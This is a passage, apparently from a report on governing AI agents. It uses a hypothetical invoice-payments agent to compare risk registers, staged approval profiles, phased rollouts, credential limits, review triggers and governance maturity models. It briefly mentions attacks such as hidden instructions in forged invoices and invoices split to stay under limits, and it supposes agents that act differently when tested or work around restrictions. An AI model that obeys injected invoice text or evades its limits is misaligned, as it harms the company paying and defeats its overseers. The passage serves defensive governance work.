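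But the register has an almost identical safeguard at Level 0, under tool misuse, which requires a person to confirm every high-impact or irreversible tool action. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), a vendor's copy of the register, gives financial transactions as an example of a high-impact action. So if the manufacturer keeps the tool-misuse risk, a person probably has to confirm every payment, which turns version A into version B. If it rates that risk one point lower and drops it, the agent may still be allowed to make payments unsupervised, as in version A.

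The agent could make a payment outside the limits by treating a £9,000 invoice as two invoices of £4,500. Only the more cautious company would keep this risk. The most useful safeguard, at Level 1, is to have the agent propose each payment and a separate program carry it out. That program could refuse a second payment against the same invoice.

The stolen credentials expose a weakness in the rule. An attacker with the credentials might empty the account, yet both companies would discard the risk because it is unlikely. A risk must reach both minimums, so a rare disaster drops out however large it is. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, by contrast, one high score always stays visible. The manufacturer could fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. (Grids that combine likelihood and impact have other faults as measurements, which a later section covers.)

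### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

All of this depends on ratings that an assessor has to justify. Khoo and colleagues give brief guidance on how to set them. Impact depends on the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is, while likelihood depends on how easily a failure recurs or an attacker can get in. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI gives a fuller list of factors.

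IMDA published the first version in January 2026, released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. The document guides organisations that build or buy agents. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical safeguards, and helping users act responsibly, and each is illustrated with companies' accounts of their deployments. It has no scoring scale or thresholds, and it refers readers to GovTech's framework for a more comprehensive list of safeguards, so an organisation can use the two together.

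| Factor | Affects | Risk is higher when | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Errors are costly, or important processes rely on the agent | High for both versions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent sees personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions | Both see confidential invoices |
| External systems | Impact and likelihood | The agent can leak data or disrupt outside systems, or outsiders can attack it | A uses a bank and email, B only email |
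| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent can change data or has a wide range of tools | A pays, B drafts |
| Reversibility | Impact | Actions are hard to undo or create obligations | A sends payments and emails, B only emails |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent chooses its own steps and has no set procedure | Similar for both |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis | Same for both |
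| Outside provider | Likelihood | The organisation cannot see or control how the agent works | Depends on whether the company buys the agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact or feed results back to one another | Low for both |

IMDA added the last two factors in version 1.5. The factor on outside providers was overdue, because so few vendors publish safety documents for their agents. The autonomy factor mainly concerns whether the agent follows a set procedure, so the effect of version B's approval step is clearer under scope and reversibility.

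These factors describe a use as a whole, whereas GovTech's ratings apply to one risk at a time. For example, access to a bank raises the impact of stolen credentials but doesn't affect the impact of a careless promise in an email. IMDA also doesn't weight the factors, so two assessors could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to rate a risk 3 or 4.

### Limiting the agent before deployment

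IMDA advises organisations to reduce the risk through design before they rely on monitoring. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, follow a set procedure for routine work, and run where a failure can do limited damage. Someone should also be able to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. The manufacturer's agent may ignore an instruction not to edit suppliers' bank details, but it can't edit them if it lacks the system permission to do so.

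Taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data move through a system, can help the manufacturer find the right limits. Here, the trace would follow the text of an invoice through to the payment. If the agent takes the account number from the invoice, a forger can redirect the money, but if it uses the number in the supplier's record, the forger would have to alter that record first.

The agent also needs its own identity, tied to a person or department that is accountable for it. As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who can approve payments up to £2,000 should not be able to authorise an agent to pay £5,000. The manufacturer already limits single payments and should also limit the daily total.

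Unlike ARC's tier, a register can reflect partial improvements like these. Taking away a capability removes its risks from the list, as version B shows. Limiting version A to £500 and known suppliers would not remove any risks. But it might lower the impact of confusing two suppliers from 3 to 2, which would take that risk below the minimum.

### What a register adds, and what it costs

A register can also include risks that don't show up in a tier. Version B's emails might not have changed its tier, but they add two risks to the register: suppliers may not realise that an AI system wrote to them, and the agent may make a promise that the company can't keep. If the agent tells a supplier that a disputed invoice will be paid on Friday, the finance team has a problem even though no money has moved. An engineer can build a safeguard against a named failure like this, and an auditor can check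 whether the safeguard exists.

A register is much less useful for ranking agents, because the number of risks depends partly on how finely they are divided. In GovTech's register, writing text brings in six risks and making payments only two, but that doesn't make writing text the greater danger. The register also doesn't determine who should approve a deployment. An organisation might therefore use a tier to choose the approver and a register to decide what the approver should ask for. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated their framework empirically, so its value in preventing failures remains unproven.

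It also takes more work. Version A needs 72 ratings, two for each of its 36 risks, compared with 12 scores in ARC, and each rating should come with a reason. Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025), in *ARCvisor*, describe manual assessments as slow, error-prone and hard to keep up to date. They built a tool in which language models read an agent's description or code, select its capabilities and draft the ratings. A person then reviews and corrects the result.

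In a small internal pilot, staff rated the tool's accuracy 4.4 out of 5 on average, and all of them judged that it more than halved the time they needed. Foo and colleagues collected these judgements in a survey and do not report timings or the number of participants, so the time saving is plausible but poorly measured. One participant found that the tool had missed a capability. This is a more serious error than a wrong rating, because the list then leaves out every risk attached to that capability and the reviewer has no entry to correct.

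Someone also has to maintain the register. Khoo and colleagues recommend reviewing it on a regular schedule as threats and regulations change. Foo and colleagues keep the risks and safeguards in central files, so every later assessment automatically picks up any change, including mistakes such as a misplaced safeguard.

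## Approving an agent stage by stage

A tier and a risk register describe an agent as it is on the day of the assessment. The manufacturer may prefer to start with version B, in which the finance team releases every payment, and move to version A once the agent has a good record. The company then has to decide what counts as a good record, who can approve the move and what would reverse it.

The World Economic Forum wrote its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) for decisions like these, in collaboration with the consultancy Capgemini. The profile records what one agent may do in one workflow, who answers for it and what evidence supports its permissions. Approving an agent in stages resembles taking on a new employee, who gains access and responsibility over time. But an agent has no reputation to protect and no moral responsibility, so the organisation has to compensate with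 supervision and limits.

### The seven sections of the profile

The right-hand column shows how the manufacturer might fill in each section for version B.

| Section | What it covers | Example for version B |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, limits and named owner | Matches invoices and drafts payments, but may not edit suppliers' bank details |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders and confidential supplier records |
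| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do freely, what needs a check first and what it may never do | May draft payments and email addresses on file, but may never release a payment |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | The agent has no bank credentials |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release and for any later increase in authority | Finance compares the drafts with its own decisions |
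| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong and what changes | A log of every draft, email and rejected payment |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation cadence | Who approved the agent, when they will review it and what forces an earlier review | Head of accounts payable and a risk manager, every six months |

A consequential event is one with a significant effect, such as a legal, financial or security one. Section C lists each of these events with the reason it matters, whether it is reversible, the check that comes before it and the person who approves it. The check can be a program, such as one that refuses payments to unlisted accounts, so Section C could allow version A. The GovTech safeguard would probably rule it out, because it requires a person to confirm every high-impact action.

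### What each gate requires

The team fills in the profile over three phases, each of which ends at a gate.

| Phase | What the team must have in place | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Design and assessment | Sections A to C, designs for D and E, and the approval route in G | Deployment owner and risk owner |
| Prepare and deploy | Working controls, test results that meet the thresholds, and live monitoring | The same two people, plus security or compliance staff if the tier requires them |
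| Monitor and improve | An up-to-date log, repeated tests and reviews held on schedule | The risk owner and other required signatories, for each increase in authority |

The deployment owner comes from the business side and answers for the agent's results. The risk owner accepts the residual risk. Both must sign, so whoever benefits from faster payments cannot approve them alone. The World Economic Forum also tells organisations to settle in advance who decides when the risk owner and the person running the agent disagree.

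At the first gate, the two owners approve a written design. The team then builds the controls and tests the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where it can't do anything irreversible. The tests should include missing information, broken tools and deliberate attacks, and should allow for the possibility that the agent behaves differently when tested. Before the second gate, the team must also practise pausing the agent, revoking its access and undoing its work. The test results count only if the configuration tested is exactly the one that goes live.

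The last phase continues until the organisation retires the agent, revokes its credentials and hands its tasks to someone else. Besides the scheduled reviews, the agent needs fresh approval during this phase after an incident, a gradual drift in behaviour, a new risk tier, or a change in its scope, context, tools or authority.

The profile is a sensible way to organise a decision, but it has no numerical thresholds, so two companies could pass the same gate with very different amounts of evidence. The World Economic Forum expects the profile to make deployment faster and less risky but offers no results from organisations that have used it, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

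### Why the design comes before the final rating

The World Economic Forum wants the team to specify the agent's design before anyone decides its risk tier, because much of the risk comes from the tools, memory and checks around the model.

Within version A, a £5,000 limit that the bank enforces deserves a better rating than the same limit written into the agent's prompt.

In practice, the team drafts the permissions in section C, designs the controls in D, rates the risk for E, and then has to return to C to set the agent's initial authority. If the rating is too high, the team can have the bank enforce the limit or ask for less authority. The team might resist a high rating if it had already built the agent, but at this stage it only has to change the design.

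In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) argue that a risk score alone should not determine how independently an agent may act. They also require evidence that the organisation's systems can support and contain the agent, permission under law, contract and policy, and a named person's acceptance of the remaining risk. Their method is an untested proposal, illustrated with a fictional bank. It usefully separates approval of a design, which lets engineers start building, from evidence that the agent is ready to use, which requires tests of the finished system.

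Few organisations describe this kind of assessment. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examines reports that 31 organisations submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the tools, data, connected systems and workflow along with the model. Others may do so without reporting it. One of the eight is a very small company, which suggests the work doesn't require a large risk department.

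### Working across organisations

Section B also records which of three deployment contexts the agent works in.

| Context | What governs identity and access | Payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: one organisation | The organisation's own systems | The agent uses only the manufacturer's records and software |
| Level 2: several organisations on one platform | The platform's rules | Suppliers' agents submit invoices through a shared purchasing platform |
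| Level 3: several organisations and platforms | No central authority | The agent settles disputes with suppliers' agents, each on its own system |

Version B looks like Level 1 except for its emails. If a supplier uses an agent to answer its mail, the two companies' agents will deal with each other, possibly without either company having decided to allow it. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent with different approval limits. It has no rule for resolving such a conflict, but it recommends verifiable identities, auditable records and clear human accountability.

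Some companies avoid the problem by keeping agents apart. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD confines agents in purchased software to that software's own ecosystem by default. MSD gives up some automation, but it doesn't have to rely on combinations of products that vendors may never have tested together.

When one agent calls on another, the second may use only the permissions that both of them hold. If a month-end agent with a £1,000 payment limit asks version A to pay £3,000, version A must refuse, even though its own limit is £5,000. If the month-end agent has no payment authority, version A cannot pay anything at its request. This prevents an agent with few permissions from using those of a more powerful one.

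A coordinating agent needs every permission that its helpers will use on its behalf, which makes it a more valuable target for an attacker. The manufacturer might do better to let the month-end agent put invoices in a queue and have version A check each one as if it came from outside.

### Moving from version B to version A

The World Economic Forum recommends giving an agent limited permissions at first and expanding them only when tests and stable live operation support it. The manufacturer could therefore add a limited trial between the two versions. The limits in this example are hypothetical.

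| Stage | Payments without human review | Daily maximum without review |
|---|---|---|
| Version B | None | £0 |
| Limited trial | Up to £500, to suppliers the company has paid before | £5,000 |
| Version A | Up to £5,000 | £25,000 |

The most obvious evidence is how often the finance team rejects or corrects a draft, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is accurate or that the clerks aren't checking. IMDA treats low rejection rates and very short review times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. The World Economic Forum suggests testing reviewers with cases whose right answer is already known. The manufacturer could add 50 faulty drafts to the real ones and block any payment from them. The clerks' low rejection rate would be good evidence about the agent if they caught 48 of the faulty drafts, but not if they caught only 20.

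Even careful review gives limited assurance about rare errors. Suppose the agent drafts 200 payments a day and the clerks find nothing wrong in 3,000 drafts, or 15 working days. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The error rate here could therefore be as high as 0.1%, or one wrong payment every five working days. To show that errors occur less than once a year, the manufacturer would need about 150,000 clean drafts, which would take three years.

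The company therefore also has to rely on the payment limit to contain losses. One error every five days would mean about 50 a year. If the company recovered nothing, it could lose up to £25,000 a year with a £500 limit and up to £250,000 with a £5,000 limit. The same clean record might justify the trial but not version A.

The calculation is also valid only if future invoices resemble past ones, and forgers will try to create invoices that don't. The team should therefore attack the agent in the sandbox with hidden instructions, altered account numbers and invoices split to stay under the limit. The team should also report payments to the wrong account separately from harmless errors, because a good average can hide a small number of unacceptable errors, as Cuneo and colleagues point out.

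Before approving version A, the risk owner might ask for:

- three months of the limited trial with no payment to an unlisted account;
- proof that the bank rejects payments above the limits, even when the agent requests them;
- a drill in which staff stop the agent and revoke its credentials within minutes;
- a comparison of the money saved with the cost of running and supervising the agent.

The profile should also state what would reduce the agent's authority. It is easier to agree on this before an incident than during one.

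| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment reaches an unlisted account | Revoke the payment credentials and investigate |
| Wrong payments exceed the agreed monthly number | Return to the limited trial |
| The payment log fails | Return to version B until it works |
| The model or a payment tool changes | Return to version B until the agent passes its tests again |
| Supplier records move to a new system | Return to version B and retest the matching |

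Returning to version B is practical only if the manufacturer still has people who can check and release 200 payments a day. If it has moved them to other jobs, managers will be reluctant to withdraw the agent's authority when they should. IMDA warns that employees' loss of skills can threaten business continuity, so the manufacturer should include the cost of keeping a few trained clerks in the cost of version A.

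### Phased rollouts in practice

IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually because testing cannot cover everything that happens in use. The May 2026 edition of its guidance describes several companies that increase their agents' authority in steps or plan to.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, rolled out its agents to customers gradually. Recruiters still approve the shortlist and the final choice, and can override the agent's recommendations. They also learn where the agent tends to fail, such as with unusual career paths. Another company could copy these checks but not the schedule, because X0PA doesn't say how long each stage lasted or what evidence it used to decide that a stage was over.

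MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest go through a quick review, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and the higher ones may also need an architecture review and testing. MSD will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run. This requirement applies to the whole company, so one team's excellent test results cannot make up for the missing software.

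Stability Solutions, a data company, already ran 26 internal agents when it built one to answer questions from outsiders. Employees screen every message before that agent sees it. The company expects to stop screening as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but it doesn't say how it will decide when. Dayos is more specific about the tickets its IT agent is forbidden to handle. It wants certain safeguards, including real-time anomaly detection, proven before the agent handles them. Dayos scored its tickets before launch and still replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days, so an assessment in advance need not take long.

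All four accounts come from the companies themselves. None includes an error rate or describes taking authority away from an agent that failed, so they show that companies use stages, but not how well the stages work.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found similar caution when it interviewed 25 organisations in 11 countries. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that none had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. Deployments were concentrated in structured tasks where someone could check the outcome and errors were limited or reversible. Many organisations let the agent work alone up to a set point and then required a person to review or approve the next step.

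Interviewees in the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deleting data, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). In customer support, for example, an agent might draft a reply that an employee corrects and sends. On this evidence, version B is ordinary practice and version A would be relatively bold.

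But the sample is small and probably favours organisations with well-controlled agents, since those with poorly controlled ones had little reason to volunteer. The OECD contacted 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk were already studying or using agents. Nine of the 25 interviewed were Japanese. The paper reports what organisations said, not measurements of what their agents did. IMDA was also interviewed, so the interviews are not entirely independent of Singapore's guidance.

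### Pilots with live credentials

A small pilot can still be risky, though people often assume it is safe. Suppose the manufacturer tries version A with ten suppliers for two weeks but gives it credentials that can pay anyone up to £5,000 at a time. A forged invoice could lead it to pay an eleventh company, and without a daily limit the loss could be as large as in full production.

Under the World Economic Forum's process, an agent that can make real payments should already have passed the second gate, whatever the team calls the project. However, organisations may decide how detailed a profile to write for each agent, whether it is an experiment or a critical system. A team could therefore write a thin profile for a "pilot" that has full access to the bank. The manufacturer could prevent this by basing the level of detail on what the agent's credentials allow, rather than on how long the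 project lasts or how many people use it.

In IMDA's account, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, builds the limit into its payroll agent's credentials. The agent computes the monthly payroll, checks expense claims and pays salaries. Before each run, the HR director issues a credential for that month only. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the expense limits and a ceiling on the total transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees the bank account numbers or salary figures.

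A manufacturer could give the agent in its pilot a similar credential, limiting it to ten suppliers and £5,000 a day in total. The daily limit wouldn't catch every mistake, because overpaying one supplier and underpaying another could leave the total unchanged. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology and gives no failure figures, so its account is best read as describing a promising design.

### Agents that never reach a gate

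An approval gate has no effect on an agent that nobody submits. Employees can now build agents with little or no programming. A clerk might make one that reads the invoice mailbox and fills in payment drafts, and colleagues might start using it because it saves them an hour a day.

The World Economic Forum says such an agent should enter the formal process when it begins to interact with company systems, work across teams or cause consequential events. The clerk's agent meets the first condition on its first day, as most useful agents would. The criteria are strict enough, but they work only if the clerk recognises that they apply and reports the agent.

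A better gate would control access. IMDA advises organisations to issue every agent's identity and permissions from a central system, so they can find agents and remove those they no longer need. If the payment software blocks unregistered agents, the clerk has to register the agent before it can work. This protection is weaker when the agent runs in the clerk's browser under the clerk's login, because its actions may look like the clerk's.

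IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with permissive default settings, covers part of that gap. Under this advice, organisations should not use the software as supplied to handle sensitive data or financial transactions, or install it on work devices that hold sensitive data. The manufacturer would also need to make approval quick for low-risk agents. If registering a simple tool takes three months, more employees will avoid registering.

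### When to review an approval

An approval can also become outdated as models improve. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the longest task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. At that rate, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. An approval reviewed only once a year could therefore rest on badly outdated assumptions about what AI can do.

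The trend, which METR measured largely on software tasks, affects the deployment when the manufacturer or its vendor changes the model. Version A itself doesn't become ten times more capable, because an agent that keeps the same model doesn't improve when newer ones are released. A more capable model may match invoices better, but it may also get around a restriction in ways the old one never tried.

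A change to an agent's model, tools or data should trigger a review, even if none is scheduled. The World Economic Forum lists tools as a trigger, but it treats a model change as a modification that the team must assess and does not require fresh approval every time. That seems too lenient for an agent that makes payments, because the existing test results belong to the old configuration. Cuneo and colleagues state the principle that earlier evidence applies only while its conditions still hold.

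Data can cause errors even when the model and tools stay the same. IMDA reports that Cyber Sierra's agent for answering security questionnaires gave inaccurate answers when its files included expired documents. The company fixed this by organising the files so that the agent used only current ones. The payments agent could fail similarly if the manufacturer merged two supplier lists and created duplicates.

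Triggers work only if someone notices the change. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds an agent for drafting reports also monitors for model changes and manages the updates, so users don't have to. A manufacturer that buys its agent should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and should regularly run its own test invoices through the agent in case the vendor forgets.

A full review after every small change would be too expensive, so IMDA recommends sorting changes into categories. A new email template might need only a quick check, while a new model would need the full set of test invoices and a temporary return to version B. The reviewer should compare the agent with the version that last received full approval, because small changes can add up to a large one, as Saxena described happening at banks.

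Scheduled reviews are still necessary because some changes happen outside the company. Forgers can use the newest models to write more convincing invoices while the manufacturer's agent stays the same. For version A, a review every three months could include new forged invoices made with current tools, since last year's forgeries may no longer be a realistic test.

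## Rating how well an organisation governs its agents

Every review, trigger and drill for the payments agent depends on the manufacturer having people and systems to carry it out. If nobody keeps a list of agents or reads the vendor's notices, a change of model can go unnoticed even if the original approval was careful. A maturity model rates this capacity by placing the organisation at one of several successive levels, each with a description.

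### From software development to AI agents

In the late 1980s, the US Department of Defense wanted a better way to judge contractors whose software arrived late and full of faults. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model, later Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Its assessors examine how a contractor develops software rather than testing the software. At level 1, success depends on individual effort. At level 2, teams plan and track each project, and at level 3 the whole organisation follows a standard process. At level 4, the organisation measures that process statistically, and at level 5 it uses the measurements to keep improving the process.

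As Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentStripes*, CMMI specifies which practices each level requires. A contractor with excellent statistics but no standard process therefore doesn't reach level 4. The international standard ISO/IEC 33020 rates each process separately on six levels, so the same contractor could rate high in testing and low in managing changes.

Both approaches assume that a good process usually leads to good results. This is reasonable for a contractor that writes similar software year after year, but less safe for agents, because the manufacturer could put versions A and B through the same process and end up with very different risks.

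### Levels for governing agents

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and covers twelve areas of governance, called domains. The model builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It mainly targets agent sprawl, in which agents multiply faster than anyone can track them. Acharya distinguishes five patterns of sprawl, which the manufacturer might encounter as follows.

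| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional duplication | Two departments each run an agent that matches the same invoices |
| Shadow agents | A clerk's unapproved agent reads the invoice mailbox |
| Orphaned agents | An agent's owner leaves and nobody takes over |
| Permission creep | An agent keeps the right to edit supplier records after the project that needed it ends |
| Unmonitored delegation chains | A month-end agent requests payments from version A and nobody logs the requests |

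Rating version A alone would miss most of these problems, because they concern who is responsible for agents and how the agents overlap.

Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, part of its guidance for companies adopting agents, describes what an assessor would see at each of its five levels.

| Level | State of governance |
|---|---|
| 100, Initial | No standards for agents, no clear owners and no monitoring |
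| 200, Repeatable | Some written policies and approval steps, which teams apply inconsistently |
| 300, Defined | Enforced rules, agents classified by purpose, criticality and autonomy, a central register and audit logs |
| 400, Capable | Partly automated controls, continuous monitoring and delegated approval of low-risk agents |
| 500, Efficient | Controls that adapt continuously, predictive risk analysis and automatic repair of many faults |

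The main difference between 200 and 300 is enforcement. At 200, the manufacturer might have a written rule that someone must review every agent before launch, but rely on clerks to remember it. At 300, it would also need a register and a way to enforce the rule.

Level 500 may not be the right target for a payments agent. Microsoft warns that companies at level 400 can automate so much that nobody understands the controls well enough to change them. Microsoft also sells tools for building agents, and treats governance partly as a way to adopt agents faster. The manufacturer might reasonably stop at 300 or 400 if more automation would leave its finance team unable to take over.

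OWASP added a maturity model to *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the model's four levels. At Level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring distinct risks, and at Level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits on autonomy. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and mandatory human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. Level 3 requires real-time monitoring, switches that pause an agent's autonomy, and software that enforces policies.

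The manufacturer might reach Level 2 by running version B under a written policy and checking the logs each month. The description of Level 2 requires an inventory of each AI system's components but doesn't mention a central list of agents. A company without such a list might meet Level 2 but not Microsoft's level 300.

An organisation can apply either scale to individual agents or workflows instead of giving the whole company a single level. Microsoft notes that organisations often operate at different levels for different agents. OWASP rates governance for each workflow so that users can compare it with the type of agent, using grids like those in the next section. A company-wide average could overstate how well the payments agent is governed if the well-governed agents were all in marketing.

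### A good average without an inventory

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) report in *The CASE Framework* that existing maturity models, including Acharya's and Microsoft's, average their scores. An average can hide a serious gap. Suppose the manufacturer rates itself from 1 to 5 in twelve areas. If it scores 4 in eleven of them, including training, access control and incident response, but 1 for its agent inventory because it has no central list of its agents, its average is 3.75.

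| Rule for combining the scores | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (11 × 4 + 1) ÷ 12 | 3.75 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 |
| 60% lowest score, 40% average | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.75 | 2.1 |

The average rounds to level 4, the second highest. The bottom row uses the weights that Telukunta and colleagues chose for their index, so that strength in one area can't fully offset weakness in another.

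The missing inventory also makes the other eleven scores unreliable, because they cover only the agents that the manufacturer knows about. Suppose managers know of ten agents, each with a named owner, while staff run six more that nobody has recorded. The manufacturer would report that 100% of its agents have owners, but the true figure could be as low as 62.5%. Its figures for logging and permissions would be unreliable for the same reason.

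Averages also encourage the wrong improvements. Raising the training score from 4 to 5 adds as much to the average as raising the inventory score from 1 to 2, and may be easier. Under the 60/40 rule, the training improvement adds about 0.03 and the inventory improvement about 0.63.

IBM reports that only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, also finds that organisations often can't list every agent they run. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, recommends building the inventory before matching controls to each agent's risk. A simple fix to the rubric would be to require a working inventory for any level above 2, whatever the average score.

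### Strict thresholds in health care

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) uses numerical thresholds instead of an average. To reach a level, an organisation must meet all seven thresholds for that level. An organisation that misses any Level 2 threshold stays at Level 1.

| Indicator | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | At least 80% | At least 95% | At least 99% |
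| Median time to revoke credentials | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less |
| Tool calls logged | At least 60% | At least 85% | At least 95% |
| Agents without an active owner or approval | 10% or less | 5% or less | 2% or less |
| Workflows limited to the patient data they need | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 95% |
| Agents outside their approved configuration | 15% or less | 8% or less | 3% or less |
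| Incidents per agent per month | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.02 or less |

The strict rule would catch the manufacturer's ownership problem if someone found the six unrecorded agents. The thresholds are also much easier to check than phrases such as "well managed".

Some of the limits are lenient. A hospital with 50 agents could have five incidents a month and still meet the Level 2 limit. Fourteen days to revoke credentials would be too slow for version A, which may need to be stopped within minutes. An organisation could also have a good median even if one agent's credentials stayed active for a year. The figures come from experts, regulatory expectations and assumptions, and nobody has calibrated them against real incidents.

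Prakash and colleagues also mix two kinds of progress. They describe Level 1 as isolated, single-purpose agents and Level 4 as a central system that coordinates many agents. A hospital that deliberately keeps its agents separate might meet every Level 4 threshold yet match the Level 1 description. MSD's practice of confining agents to their own software shows that such separation can be sensible.

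### What the simulations assumed

Prakash and colleagues tested their approach with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random events. They invented three hospital organisations, with 150, 400 and 800 beds, and simulated each under four forms of governance: none, a register of agents, a general risk framework and their own full framework. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for 12,000 runs in total, and each run covered six simulated months.

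The researchers set the chance of each of seven kinds of failure. Each month, for example, an agent had an 8% chance of drifting from its approved scope and a 4% chance of facing a prompt injection, before adjustments for the agent's sensitivity. They also set the share of failures that governance would detect at 25–50% for the general framework and 78–92% for their own. They assumed that their framework would start at half strength and reach 97% by the sixth month.

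In the simulation, their framework reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. The seven monthly failure probabilities add up to 0.32 expected failures per agent per month. If governance catches about two thirds of these, roughly in line with the detection rates in the runs, about 0.11 remain. The simulated figure for the medium-sized organisation was 0.11 to 0.12, so the researchers had largely assumed the benefit when they set the simulation's inputs.

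When Prakash and colleagues raised the failure rates by half and doubled the growth in agents, the reduction in incidents was still 56%. But this test did not change the detection rates, which matter most. When they let the framework's effectiveness stall at about 74%, incidents rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. They say this removes about 80% of the benefit, though their figures imply a loss closer to 45%.

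The simulation is more useful for showing the effect of the strict rule. Organisations with only a register never reached Level 2, and those with the full framework reached it in only 18–21% of runs. In the medium-sized organisation, average results under the full framework met six of the seven Level 2 thresholds, but the incident result was 0.12, above the limit of 0.10.

This last threshold makes the model hard to test. An organisation can't reach a higher level without a low incident rate, so higher-level organisations will have fewer incidents by definition. A fair test would have to leave incidents out of the rating and check whether the other six indicators predicted them.

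Prakash and colleagues tried something similar for two indicators, within the simulation and without governance. In the medium-sized organisation, higher numbers of ownerless or drifting agents were followed by more incidents the next month (correlations of about 0.6). In the large one, they were followed by fewer incidents (correlations of about −0.5). They suggest that incidents had levelled off there while the other problems kept growing. Whatever the explanation, the manufacturer shouldn't rely on a rising count of ownerless agents to predict an incident in time.

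Acharya also ran a simulation 750 times across five business scenarios and five maturity levels, or 30 times per combination if the runs were divided evenly. Simulated companies at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1, completed 32.6% more tasks effectively, and had 94.3% lower sprawl scores.

These results come from simulated companies, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions about how better governance reduces incidents. They are not independent evidence that a real company would see a similar drop.

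Acharya reports highly significant differences between all levels, with average outcomes more than two standard deviations apart, but in a simulation the modeller also controls how much companies at the same level differ. Real companies at the same level probably vary far more because their staff, suppliers and luck differ. The headline comparison is with Level 1, whereas a manager usually has to decide whether moving up one level is worth the cost.

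### What surveys can add

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey scored their answers on a four-level scale. The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 in 2025, and about a third of organisations reached level 3 or above for governing agents.

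The rise is hard to interpret. McKinsey's earlier survey, described in *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and rated four dimensions. In 2026, McKinsey added a fifth, agent governance, which was one of the weaker dimensions and so may have lowered the average and hidden some improvement. But the respondents also changed, and a different mix of companies could produce a rise without any company improving.

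Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Only 21% said their organisations had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete audit trails. The manufacturer's monthly log check would fall short of real-time monitoring.

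The two surveys measure different things, so their figures of a third and a fifth don't contradict each other. Both rely on what people report about their own organisations. A sample of thousands reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for respondents being too optimistic.

A smaller survey suggests how large that optimism might be. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of 202 technology and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. The security company Cequence commissioned the survey and benefits if companies think they need help, so the exact gap should be read with some caution. Still, the gap is a good reason to ask for access records instead of a self-rating.

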